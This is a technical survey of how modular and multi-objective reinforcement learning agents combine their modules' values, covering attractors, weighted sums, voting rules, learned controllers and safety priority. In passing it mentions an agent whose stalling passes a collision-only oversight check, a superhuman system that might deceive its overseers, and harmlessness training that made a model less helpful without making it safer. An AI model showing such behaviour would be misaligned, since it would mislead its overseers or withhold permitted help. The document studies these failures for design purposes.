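The left-hand side is the highest total value that any single action can achieve. On the right, each module contributes the value of its own best action, even though the agent can take only one action. In the crowd example, the best single action scores 1.4, while the modules' separate best values add up to 1.9. With γ at 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.71, so the condition holds. If Q-learning had produced these values and the robot could pause for a step without a penalty to either module, it would pause forever. It avoids this only because Wait carries a large penalty for Deliver.

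Attractors also appear in ordinary navigation. Laroche and colleagues place an agent next to a wall, with three pieces of fruit each two steps away in a different direction. A step towards one piece moves the agent away from the other two. Walking into the wall scores 3γ², and a step towards any fruit scores γ + 2γ³, so the agent keeps walking into the wall for any γ between 0.5 and 1. An agent can also wander among several such states without reaching a goal, which would be harder to recognise than standing still.

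Some tasks have no attractors. If no action is ever worse for any module than losing a turn, as in some scheduling problems, the agent keeps making progress. A low enough discount factor also rules out attractors in a deterministic task where the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. With four possible moves, the guarantee requires a γ of at most 1/3. A reward five steps away then counts for only 0.4% of its value, so the agent is extremely short-sighted.

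### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested these ideas on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, gaining 1 point for each piece of fruit and losing 10 for touching either of two ghosts that move at random. Each of the 75 possible fruit positions has a 50% chance of starting with fruit, and a game lasts at most 300 steps. The game has about 10²⁸ possible states, but the module for one fruit position needs information only about where the player is and whether that fruit is still there.

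The experiment compared three assumptions that a module can make about the agent's future actions. "Egocentric" planning assumes, as Q-learning does, that the agent will always take the module's preferred action. "Agnostic" planning assumes that all future actions will be random. "Empathic" planning tries to predict the arbiter's choices, as Sarsa does.

| Planning method | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
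| Egocentric | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Egocentric | 0.9 | Went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | Rarely ate all the fruit |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Near-optimal, but had trouble with the last few pieces |

The second row shows an attractor in practice. The player scored barely better than a simple linear Q-learner, but it still avoided the ghosts perfectly, so an overseer who checked only for collisions would have found nothing wrong.

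The agnostic player had trouble because random moves near a ghost often end in a collision, so its modules predicted large penalties even where a competent player would be safe. When little fruit was left, these penalties outweighed the remaining rewards even if the ghosts were far away. An agnostic agent would likewise refuse to cross a bridge, because someone walking on it at random would probably fall off.

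The short-sighted egocentric player did surprisingly well, usually finishing about 20 turns sooner, because going to the nearest fruit happens to be a good strategy in this maze. But when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the weak signals from distant fruit disappeared, and the empathic player did better even with noise that had 100 times the variance. This makes empathic planning the safer choice in general, although the evidence comes from a single small game.

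Empathic planning also has a theoretical weakness. It converges to the best overall policy if every module observes the full state. If a module observes only its own fruit, it has to estimate what the arbiter will do in response to everything else, and learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. Laroche and colleagues saw no failures to converge in their experiments. But partial views are the main reason for using modules, so the guarantee is missing in most cases where designers would want it.

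A smaller experiment suggests why adding egocentric values can help despite the attractors. The researchers trained networks to predict the value of each state in a 5×5 grid with five pieces of fruit, using only 1,000 examples. With perfect predictions, the true return gave better play than the sum of egocentric values. But the networks learned the egocentric values more easily and played better with them. They learned even faster with a separate output for each module. The advantage tended to disappear when γ was close to 1, because of attractors.

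### Balanced policies that no weights can select

When Q-decomposition works as intended, it finds the policy that maximises the sum of the modules' rewards. A single learner with that sum as its reward would aim for the same policy. The modules make the learning problem smaller, but the designer still has to decide whether a sum is the right thing to maximise.

This is a central question in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the reward is a vector, meaning a list with one number for each objective. A designer who knows how to trade the objectives off can collapse the list into one number, or scalar. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the usual linear form:

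R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_d R_d

The weights w express how much each of the d objectives matters. Q-decomposition with equal weights is the plain sum.

Other designers prefer to see the options before they choose. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates are the possible compromises, and their results form the Pareto front. Peitz and Hotegni (2024), in *Multi-objective Deep Learning*, explain that with two objectives the front is normally a line, and that each choice of weights gives a point on it. However, some points on the front cannot be reached with any choice of weights.

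Suppose a robot serves two districts and has three possible policies. The first scores (1, 0), which is excellent for district 1 and useless for district 2. The second scores (0, 1), and the third scores (0.4, 0.4). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If district 1 has weight w and district 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted scores are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weight selects the third policy. As w rises past 0.5, the robot switches from neglecting district 1 to neglecting district 2.

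The balanced policy would win at equal weights if it scored (0.6, 0.6). On a graph, the line between the two extreme policies passes through (0.5, 0.5). A weighted sum can select a point above that line, but not one below it. Other rules can select a point below the line. Maximising the smaller of the two scores selects (0.4, 0.4), and so does minimising the worst loss. Peitz and Hotegni describe further methods, such as maximising one objective subject to limits on the others, but these usually make the optimisation problem harder.

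Whether the weighted sum has missed anything valuable depends on what the scores represent. A robot that tossed a coin each morning to decide which district to serve would average (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced policy on both scores. For parcels delivered over a year, the average may be all that matters. But if one district needs medicine daily, a good average doesn't make up for the days when the robot is elsewhere.

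### Is one number enough?

The limits of weighted sums are part of a wider dispute about scalar rewards. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising one reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that minimises its hunger needs perception, memory, planning and motor control, and a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness needs many of the same abilities. On this view, separate goals for each ability create an unnecessary problem, because the designer then has to combine them. Silver and colleagues cite Go, where programmers had struggled to integrate separate methods for openings, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero learned all of these together from a reward for winning.

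They allow that an agent may have several objectives, but hold that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk and trade-offs over time. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations miss parts of the Pareto front, as in the two-district example. They also reverse the claim that a scalar is the more general case. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors can also handle scalars, but not the reverse.

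The two-district example shows the limits of fixed linear weights, which is a narrower point than the limits of scalars. A designer could simply give the balanced policy a reward of 1 and the others 0. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a scalar reward can express. The preferences must meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
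- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, when the alternative is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: placing the same event before two possible histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount that depends only on that event.

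A preference for the balanced policy can satisfy all of these conditions, but some reasonable preferences cannot. A city might be indifferent between serving district 1 and district 2, yet prefer to toss a coin because that is fairer. This violates independence, which requires the coin toss to be exactly as good as either option. Strict priority for safety violates continuity, because no gamble with any chance of harm would be as good as a safe but modest result.

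Without the fifth condition, a scalar reward still exists, but calculating it may require the agent's whole history. For example, a reward for the smaller of two running totals depends on what has happened so far. A designer can often handle this by adding the totals to the state, though this makes the learning problem larger.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues against scalar rewards using the example of an agent that must gather food while keeping risk within a set limit. If foraging every day is too risky and never foraging yields no food, the best policy may be to forage at random on half the days. Maximising a scalar never requires such randomness, because at least one non-random policy always does equally well. The paper also cites a 2022 proof by Miura that vector rewards can express strictly more than scalar ones.

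Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. A hungry animal values food more and a thirsty one values water more, so the relative value of food and water keeps changing. This is weaker evidence against scalar reward than it seems, because a scalar reward can depend on how hungry the animal is. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* opposes the scalar view but concedes this point.

The practical arguments for vectors are better. An agent that has learned each objective separately can adapt quickly when its priorities change. It can also explain a decision by showing what it gave up on each objective and what a different trade-off would have produced. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that such an agent could recognise an unfamiliar trade-off and hand the decision to a person. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, and the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against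 production. The system could shut down safely if nobody were available to decide.

These benefits require the agent to keep the separate values and use them when it acts. A vector reward that a designer combines into one number before training provides none of them. Vector rewards can still be badly chosen, since every entry can be wrong. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would not guarantee control over a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.

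### Helpfulness and safety in language models

Developers of language models often have to trade off objectives during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. The standard version gives each answer a single score, which can mix up distinct criteria, as *LEMUR* (2026) points out. LEMUR instead learns a separate reward model for each objective and trains a set of policies with different trade-offs, though for continuous control tasks rather than for language.

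Even a simple fixed weight needs care. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents, which look up information to answer questions, on this reward:

reward = answer score + 0.25 × retrieval progress

Both terms run from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one, regardless of how good the search was. But the search term can reverse smaller differences. An answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search gets a total of 0.85, while one that scores 0.8 with no retrieval progress gets 0.8. Before choosing this weight, the researchers compared several on 3,840 saved attempts and measured how often each would reverse the ranking of two answers. This check takes little effort, and a designer could also run it on a safety term.

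Strict priority is an alternative to weights, but it is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains language models to propose scientific ideas. If an idea meets at least four of the five primary criteria, the system counts only those five, and otherwise it counts all the criteria. By the printed formula, an idea that meets three primary and four secondary criteria scores 7, which is higher than the 5 given to an idea that meets every primary criterion.

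In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the weights vary with the user's request. Their reward model, which is for language models that also take images, has separate output layers, or "heads", for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it learns how much each should count for a particular request. Suppose one answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and a more careful answer scores 1 for both. If only helpfulness counts, the first answer scores higher, 2 to 1. With equal weights of 0.5, the careful answer scores higher, 1 to 0.5.

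To produce the training data, six models wrote answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each one five times. It scored helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and chose their weights from five preset options. The researchers shifted the weight towards whichever objective the ratings agreed on more.

They compared three designs on pairs of answers whose labelled scores differed by at least 2. The figures show how often each reward model preferred the answer with the higher label:

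| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | – | – | 79.1% |
| Separate heads first, combination learned later | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Separate heads and combination learned together | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Learning the heads together with their combination had a large advantage. This fits theoretical results from 2025, which Wen and colleagues extend, that heads trained jointly make smaller errors than heads trained independently. But the same GPT-4o procedure produced both the training and test labels, so the 96.3% measures how well the reward model reproduces GPT-4o's trade-offs, not whether people would agree with them.

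The comparison models show that training on one objective can hurt performance on another. Wen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, and used a test called BeaverTails-V to measure how often judges preferred each new version's answers to the original's, which score 50% by definition. Training on harmlessness data alone cut the helpfulness score to 37.1% and left harmlessness at 48.6%, so on this test the model became less helpful without becoming safer. On another benchmark, MSSBench, the same training raised the safety score from 36.5% to 50.5%. Training on both kinds of data gave 45.8% for helpfulness and 56.1% for harmlessness on BeaverTails-V. Wen and colleagues report that their full method beat the baselines by 5% to 20% on most of the safety benchmarks.

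The heads score answers only during training. The finished language model is a single policy, so a user or overseer cannot see or adjust the weights behind an answer. One preset option also gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and harmlessness a weight of 0. If GPT-4o wrongly selects that option for a dangerous request, the harmlessness head can score the answers correctly and still have little or no effect on what the model learns.

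## What if the modules' values cannot be compared?

Adding values and bidding losses both assume that a difference of 0.1 means the same thing in every module. Suppose instead that a programmer multiplies all of Deliver's rewards by ten. Its Q-values at the crowd grow tenfold too:

| Action | Deliver, rewards × 10 | Caution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Around | 8 | 0.6 | 8.6 |
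| Wait | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

Deliver still ranks the three actions in the same order, and it would behave as before if it controlled the robot alone. But Through now has the highest sum, instead of Around. Under loss bidding, the robot used to wait, but now it goes through the crowd because Deliver bids 7 against Caution's 0.8. Minimising the worst loss also selects Through, because Deliver would lose 2 if the robot went around.

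Much smaller changes can also affect which action has the highest sum. It is Wait if Deliver's rewards are multiplied by less than 0.6, Around if they are multiplied by between 0.6 and 2.5, and Through if they are multiplied by more than 2.5. The same two modules can therefore produce any of the three actions without either changing its preferences.

Deliver's behaviour doesn't show what size its values should be, so a programmer who tests the module alone will never notice a mismatch with the other modules. A team that writes all the modules together can agree on a common unit, such as the cost of one late parcel, but programmers who work separately have no such unit.

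Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, works through a case where this kills the bunny. The wolf stands between the bunny and the food, so moving right leads towards both:

| Move | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum | Sum with FindFood × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 7.60 |
| Left | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 7.15 |

With the original rewards the bunny moves left and survives, but with the larger ones it moves right and the wolf eats it. FindFood's value for moving right is only 0.18 higher than its value for moving left, while AvoidWolf's value for moving left is 1.35 higher than its value for moving right. Multiplying FindFood's rewards by any factor above 7.5 therefore reverses the decision. (Simpkins prints 0.72 for FindFood's value of moving left, but the calculation beside it gives 0.62.)

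### Five properties that cannot hold together

A designer might hope to find a better rule, one that ignores scale and has no other faults. Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas showed in 2006 that no such rule exists. They treated the modules as voters and the agent's action as the result of an election. Simpkins and Isbell list the five properties that they wanted the rule to have:

- Universality: the rule works for any set of modules, whatever their preferences.
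- Unanimity: if every module prefers action A, the agent takes A.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the choice between A and B depends only on how the modules rate A and B, and not on whether some third action is available.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's Q-values by a positive number does not change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no rule has all five properties. This is a version of a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Summing lacks scale invariance but has the others, and always obeying Caution has all but non-dictatorship.

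Letting the modules vote removes the problem of scale because it ignores the size of their values, but it fails for a robot with a different set of three modules. Deliver ranks faster options higher. Battery ranks options by how much charge they save, so standing still comes first and the long way round comes last. Courtesy ranks options by how little they obstruct people, and a robot parked on the pavement is an obstruction, though a smaller one than a robot pushing through.

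| Module | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Through | Around | Wait |
| Battery | Wait | Through | Around |
| Courtesy | Around | Wait | Through |

Two of the three modules rank Through above Around, two rank Around above Wait, and two rank Wait above Through. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the robot picks, two modules rank the same alternative above it. A knockout contest would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the order of the rounds. Wait wins if the arbiter compares Through with Around first, while Through wins if it starts with Around and Wait.

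Suppose the arbiter somehow picks Through, and roadworks then close the Around route. Between the two remaining options, Wait beats Through by two votes to one. The robot has changed its behaviour because it lost an option it was not going to take, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the arbiter had first picked Around or Wait, losing a different option would have had the same effect.

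### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible set of modules. A designer who controls which modules go into the agent may never encounter a cycle. For example, majority voting produces no cycles if the actions can be ordered from boldest to most cautious and each module ranks an action lower the further it is from the module's top choice. Deliver and Caution both fit this pattern, but Battery does not, because it ranks the middle action last. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often a rule will fail or how much harm it will do when it does. If the modules' scales match, the designer doesn't need scale invariance and can add the modules' values.

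If the agent multiplies the modules' values for each option, scaling one module's values by a positive factor doesn't change which option wins. With the original values, Through scores 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1, Around scores 0.48 and Wait scores 0.27. If Deliver's values are ten times larger, all three products are ten times larger and Around still wins. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists this rule among several ways of combining reward models. It describes the rule as the only one of its kind that treats all objectives alike, never picks an option that is worse than another on every objective, and has both scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

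The rule does not satisfy universality, because it needs positive values and a meaningful zero. Two large penalties would multiply into a large positive score. Moving a module's zero point also changes the result, even though the module's preferences stay the same. If Deliver earned a steady bonus that added 10 to all its values, the products would be 1.1, 6.48 and 9.27, and the robot would wait. The bonus reduces Deliver's influence because it shrinks the relative differences between Deliver's values.

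The same theorem applies to reward models fitted to several people's judgements. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that any such model combines people's preferences and so must give up one of the classical properties, and that designers usually leave this choice implicit.

### Putting the values on one scale

An arbiter can try to rescale the modules' values automatically. Tajmajer's vacuum cleaner, for instance, rescaled each module's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. If an arbiter does this at the crowd and then adds the rescaled values, Through scores 1, Around 1.34 and Wait 1, whatever the size of Deliver's rewards.

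But stretching the values separately in each state discards how much the choice of action affects a module's expected reward. On an empty pavement, Caution might value the three actions at 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90. After stretching, these become 0, 1 and 0, and Caution has as much influence as it would if the robot were about to hit someone. Tajmajer's decision values restore some of this information, but they are predictions of reward size, so a module with larger rewards gains influence again. Simpkins describes a 2015 method by Zhang, Song and Ballard with the same drawback. It weights each module by the standard deviation of its Q-values in the current state, which also grows tenfold when the rewards do.

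Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, average the spread over many states instead. Their modules are ethical theories. In their simple version, utilitarianism counts everyone who comes to harm, while deontology counts only the harm the agent causes. It is unclear how many units of one theory's values equal a unit of the other's, or whether the question has an answer. Each theory i has a credence Cᵢ, the designer's degree of belief in it. They want a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the scale of its values.

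Their method, variance voting, gives each action the score

Σᵢ Cᵢ [ Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s) ] / σᵢ

and takes the action with the highest score. Here μᵢ(s) is the theory's average Q-value over the actions available in state s. To find σᵢ, the method measures the variance of the theory's Q-values across actions, averages it over the states that the agent meets, and takes the square root. Multiplying a theory's values by ten multiplies σᵢ by ten as well, so the score stays the same. And because σᵢ is an average over states, a theory still has more influence in a state where it has more at stake. If the crowd were the only state the robot ever met, credences of 0.5 each would give scores of −0.15 for Through, 0.27 for Around and −0.12 for Wait.

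Once the σᵢ have settled, this is a weighted sum with weights Cᵢ/σᵢ. It satisfies unanimity but has the same limitations as any weighted sum. The σᵢ may not settle, because they and the agent's behaviour depend on each other. They did settle in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, but the two researchers also constructed a case in which the σᵢ cannot settle.

Variance voting lacks independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ecoffet and Lehman showed this in a grid-world version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one. In one version, the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" that harms a large number of people:

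| Theory | Divert, hitting one | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Doomsday was never the best option under either theory. But when the doomsday option was available, the agent did nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose there are always ten people on the track. Without doomsday, there are only two options to compare, so each theory's vote is equally strong, and the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding doomsday, with its value of −300, makes utilitarianism's spread so large that the difference between −1 and −10 has little effect on its vote. The agent now needs a credence of about 77% in utilitarianism to divert the trolley.

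In this example the designer could delete doomsday from the list, since every theory rates it worst. Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend that fix to more complex cases. Safety modules seem especially vulnerable to this problem. A module like Caution is likely to rate some available actions as catastrophic, and each of those actions would reduce Caution's influence over ordinary risks.

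### Voting with a budget

Ecoffet and Lehman also tested a scheme that never compares the theories' values. In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for a whole episode. At every step it votes for or against each action, and the votes it casts use up its budget. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory learns by reinforcement learning to vote in the way that brings the best result by its own standard. Multiplying a theory's values by ten does not give it more votes.

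Adding the doomsday option did not affect Nash voting, but the theories' tactical voting caused other problems. In a single trolley problem, a theory gains nothing by saving votes, so both theories used their whole budget. The one with the higher credence won, no matter how many people were on the track. When each theory had to spread one budget over two trolley problems in a row, it learned to save votes if the stakes in the first were low, and the number of people then affected the outcome.

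Nash voting was also bad at finding compromises. In another test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it so that it hit two people, or do nothing. These options were worth −1, −2 and −X under utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise when X is large. Variance voting chose it if the credences in the two theories were similar, but Nash voting almost never did. W-learning has the same weakness in the crowd example.

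Training under Nash voting was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, but did not test, that a theory might learn to make its rivals use up their votes by creating high-stakes situations for them. They don't recommend one scheme over the other, and they expect the right choice to depend on the theories and the task. They also allow that a common scale may exist but be hard to find, in which case people could help find it by judging sample cases.

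### A controller with its own reward

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas preferred to give up non-dictatorship. They proposed a "benevolent dictator", a special module that decides which of the others to obey, but did not specify how it would decide. Simpkins and Isbell filled the gap with an algorithm called Arbi-Q, whose controller is itself a reinforcement learner. (The learned switch in Humphrys's house robot was an earlier controller of this type.) At each time step:

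1. The controller observes the state and picks a module, usually the one with the highest value in its own table.
2. That module picks an action, usually its favourite, and the agent carries it out.
3. The controller receives a reward of its own and updates its value for picking that module in that state.
4. Every module updates its Q-values from its own reward, whether or not the controller picked it.

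The controller never reads the modules' Q-values, so their scales don't matter. In Simpkins's example, the wolf is between the bunny and the food. The controller gets a reward of 1 for food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Looking two steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, obeying FindFood is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, because the wolf eats the bunny on the second step. Obeying AvoidWolf is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the controller obeys AvoidWolf, even if FindFood's rewards are ten times larger.

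Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with GM-Sarsa, the method that adds values, in the full bunny world. FindFood received 1 for food and −0.1 on all other steps, and AvoidWolf received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 on all other steps. With these rewards, the two methods reached similar scores. They then multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten to simulate swapping in a module written by another programmer. GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q's score didn't drop. Arbi-Q also did equally well whether its modules learned by Sarsa or by Q-learning.

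The immunity to scale follows from the design, and the experiment confirms it. The scores are weaker evidence of which method is better, because Simpkins and Isbell used the controller's reward as the test score, and Arbi-Q trained directly on that reward while GM-Sarsa did not.

Writing the controller's reward also brings back the original problem, since someone has to decide how many meals make up for being eaten by the wolf. In Simpkins and Isbell's reward, one meal is enough, because food is worth 0.5 more than an uneventful step and being eaten is worth 0.5 less. A bunny that alternated between eating and being eaten would average 0.5 per step, the same as one that stayed safe and never ate. If the reward left out safety entirely, the controller would have no incentive to follow a safety module. Simpkins and Isbell suggest asking why the agent has each of its goals, or thinking of the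 reward as the score in a video game, but they acknowledge that designers need better techniques.

This still helps, because the trade-off is now in one place, where a designer can read and change it, and no longer depends on the sizes of several modules' rewards.

Simpkins and Isbell say that the other desirable properties still hold once a controller is in charge. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, and independence of irrelevant alternatives can fail. Suppose Caution proposes Around, Deliver proposes Through, and the controller has learned to obey Caution. The robot then gains a fourth action, Turn Back, which Caution ranks even higher but which gives the controller very little reward. Obeying Caution would now mean turning back, so the controller obeys Deliver instead and the robot goes through the crowd. Adding Turn Back has changed the robot's choice from Around to Through, even though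 the robot never turns back.

### Learning weights instead of picking a winner

In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) retested Arbi-Q and confirmed that reward scales did not affect it. But they also found a problem that Simpkins and Isbell had not discussed, which is that Arbi-Q learned slowly and settled on poor policies. In their version of the bunny world, the predator almost always follows the bunny. The bunny ignores the predator and may die if the controller selects the food module, but it collects no food if the controller always selects the predator module. Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the graphs in Simpkins and Isbell's paper have different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q had needed orders of magnitude more training than GM-Sarsa to reach a similar score.

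Their alternative, GRACIAS, has a controller that gives each module a weight between 0 and 1 in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ wᵢ(s) Qᵢ(s, a)

and the controller learns its weights from a reward for the whole task. If Deliver's values are ten times too large, weights of 0.1 for Deliver and 1 for Caution restore the original proportions, and the robot goes around the crowd. Plain summing is the special case in which all the weights are equal, and Arbi-Q is the case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

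GRACIAS learned good policies in the bunny world, a racetrack task and the Atari game Qbert, even when the modules' reward scales did not match. Summing did badly in these tests, but Gupta and colleagues had deliberately picked reward sizes that it handles poorly. In a fairer test on Qbert, with matched rewards, summing still failed to learn a good policy. Gupta and colleagues think this is because each module's importance changes from state to state, which fixed weights cannot capture. A single deep Q-network with no modules eventually played about as well as GRACIAS, so the modules mainly made learning faster.

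When the modules and the controller train together, each must learn while the other is changing. Gupta and colleagues argue that training still converges, at least to a local optimum, if the modules learn much faster than the controller. The controller then barely changes while the modules learn, so they have nearly finished adapting to it each time it updates.

*APC-RL* (2026) avoids the difficulty by not training the selector. It picks policy l with a probability proportional to exp(Vₗ(s)/η), where Vₗ(s) is the policy's estimate of how well it will do from state s, and η sets how strongly the selector favours high estimates. In its tests, this was more stable and performed better than a learned selector. But the formula compares the policies' values directly, so a policy whose values were multiplied by ten would be picked far more often than it should be.

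### Judging policies by their predicted results

An arbiter can also ignore the policies' own values and predict where each policy would lead. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives such an arbiter six policies, each trained with a different algorithm. All six have the same goal, such as moving cubes to target positions, but their values cannot be compared because some algorithms learn expected rewards, one learns a type of distance, and one learns no values.

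The arbiter uses a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It works in three steps:

1. For each policy, the world model predicts what would happen if that policy controlled the agent for the next k steps, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on the task.
2. A single value function rates the predicted states by how promising they are for reaching the goal, and each policy gets the rating of its best state.
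3. The agent follows the policy with the highest rating for k real steps, and then the arbiter compares all six again.

None of the policies needs retraining. Over 18 simulated tasks, the arbiter succeeded in 58% of episodes on average. Using the best single policy for each task gave 44%, and switching at random gave 39%.

Quan and colleagues also compared the arbiter with a perfect choice of one policy per episode. They ran every policy on every episode and counted a success if any of them succeeded. These are the results for the two tasks that they highlight, one with two cubes and one with several kinds of object:

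| Task | Best single policy for the task | Best single policy for each episode, in hindsight | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 36% | 57% | 69% |
| Scene with several objects | 52% | 74% | 87% |

A selector that uses only one policy per episode cannot beat the results in the third column, so the arbiter must have gained from switching within episodes. In one two-cube episode, it used one policy to move the gripper to the next cube and another to grasp and place it. The first policy alone completed the whole task only 5% of the time. Across all 18 tasks, the arbiter was significantly better than the hindsight choice on seven and significantly worse on five.

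Another experiment shows that matching the reward scales is not enough to make values comparable. Quan and colleagues took three of the policies whose value functions estimate the same quantity, from the same rewards and with the same discount factor. The arbiter did 4 percentage points worse than the best of the three when it rated each policy's predicted states with that policy's own value function, and 11 points better when it used a shared value function. With the separate value functions, the arbiter favoured the policy with the most optimistic value function. In a maze task, it kept choosing a policy that succeeds 19% of the time over one that succeeds 90%.

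A module that overestimates its Q-values outside its area of expertise can beat the module with the right answer. Underestimates do no harm there, because another module wins. In *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Ring and Schaul address overestimation by having each module learn to predict its own error. Each module subtracts the predicted error from its Q-values before the arbiter compares them. With this change, two very simple modules quickly learned a task that neither could have learned alone. The method can still fail if a module is wrong and doesn't predict its error.

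The choice of shared value function matters a great deal. When Quan and colleagues replaced theirs with their alternative version, average success fell by about 20 points. Replacing the learned world model with a perfect simulator raised it by only 2. Choosing a shared value function would be harder for modules with different goals. For Deliver and Caution, it would have to specify how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. Arbi-Q's designer faces the same decision when writing the controller's reward.

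The arbiter also did poorly in one simple maze. It succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 89% for random switching and at least 94% for a rule that changed policy only when the agent got stuck. Quan and colleagues explain that the arbiter can keep choosing a policy that has stalled.

### When a selector collapses onto one module

A learned selector can end up using one module for everything. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) calls this "module collapse" and traces it to a feedback loop. One module starts slightly ahead, through lucky starting values or faster early learning, so the selector chooses it more often. The extra training improves that module, so the selector chooses it even more often and eventually stops choosing the others. At each point the chosen module is the best available, but only because the others have had so little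 training.

*Modular Networks* (2018) illustrates collapse with data that follow two different straight lines. Two modules could each learn one line, but a collapsed selector uses a single module for all the data. The paper found that collapsed networks fit their training data less well than networks that had not collapsed. Earlier researchers had added a penalty to make the selector use different modules for different examples. *Modular Networks* instead avoids collapse by training the modules and the selector for enough steps in each round.

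Agents that also learn when to switch can collapse in another way. In the option-critic architecture, the agent learns a set of policies, called options, and when to end each one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways this fails if the settings are wrong. Either every option ends after a single action, or one option never ends and takes over the whole task. In both cases the agent is no better than an ordinary learner with one policy.

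Arbi-Q weakens the feedback loop because all its modules learn at every step, including those the controller did not pick. Quan and colleagues' arbiter avoids the loop because its policies are already trained. A learning controller can still stop picking a module before learning when it is useful. If a delivery robot trained almost entirely on empty pavements, its controller would have few chances to learn when to pick Caution.

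Some designs push the selector towards using fewer modules. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* penalises its arbiter for spreading control across the four controllers. The spread is measured by entropy, which would be about 1.39 if all four had equal weight and 0 if one had all of it. After training, the entropy averaged 0.046, which is roughly its value when one controller has 99% of the weight.

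An arbiter would have low entropy if it switched decisively between controllers as the situation changed, but also if it had stopped using the avoid controller altogether. The paper warns that selectivity does not guarantee good switching, and suggests penalising uneven use of the controllers or adding a separate reflex for escaping predators. To tell the two cases apart, a designer would need to record which controller leads in each kind of situation, especially whether avoid takes over when the predator is close.

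## Can a safety module be given the last word?

When an arbiter adds values or compares bids, Deliver can overrule Caution if it has enough to gain, or if its rewards are simply on a larger scale. A designer can prevent this by fixing the priority in advance. The strictest version is a lexicographic order, in which the arbiter keeps only the actions that tie for Caution's highest value and uses Deliver's values to choose among them. At the crowd, Caution's highest value is 0.9 for Wait, so the robot waits. Multiplying Deliver's rewards by ten or adding more Deliver modules for more customers doesn't change this.

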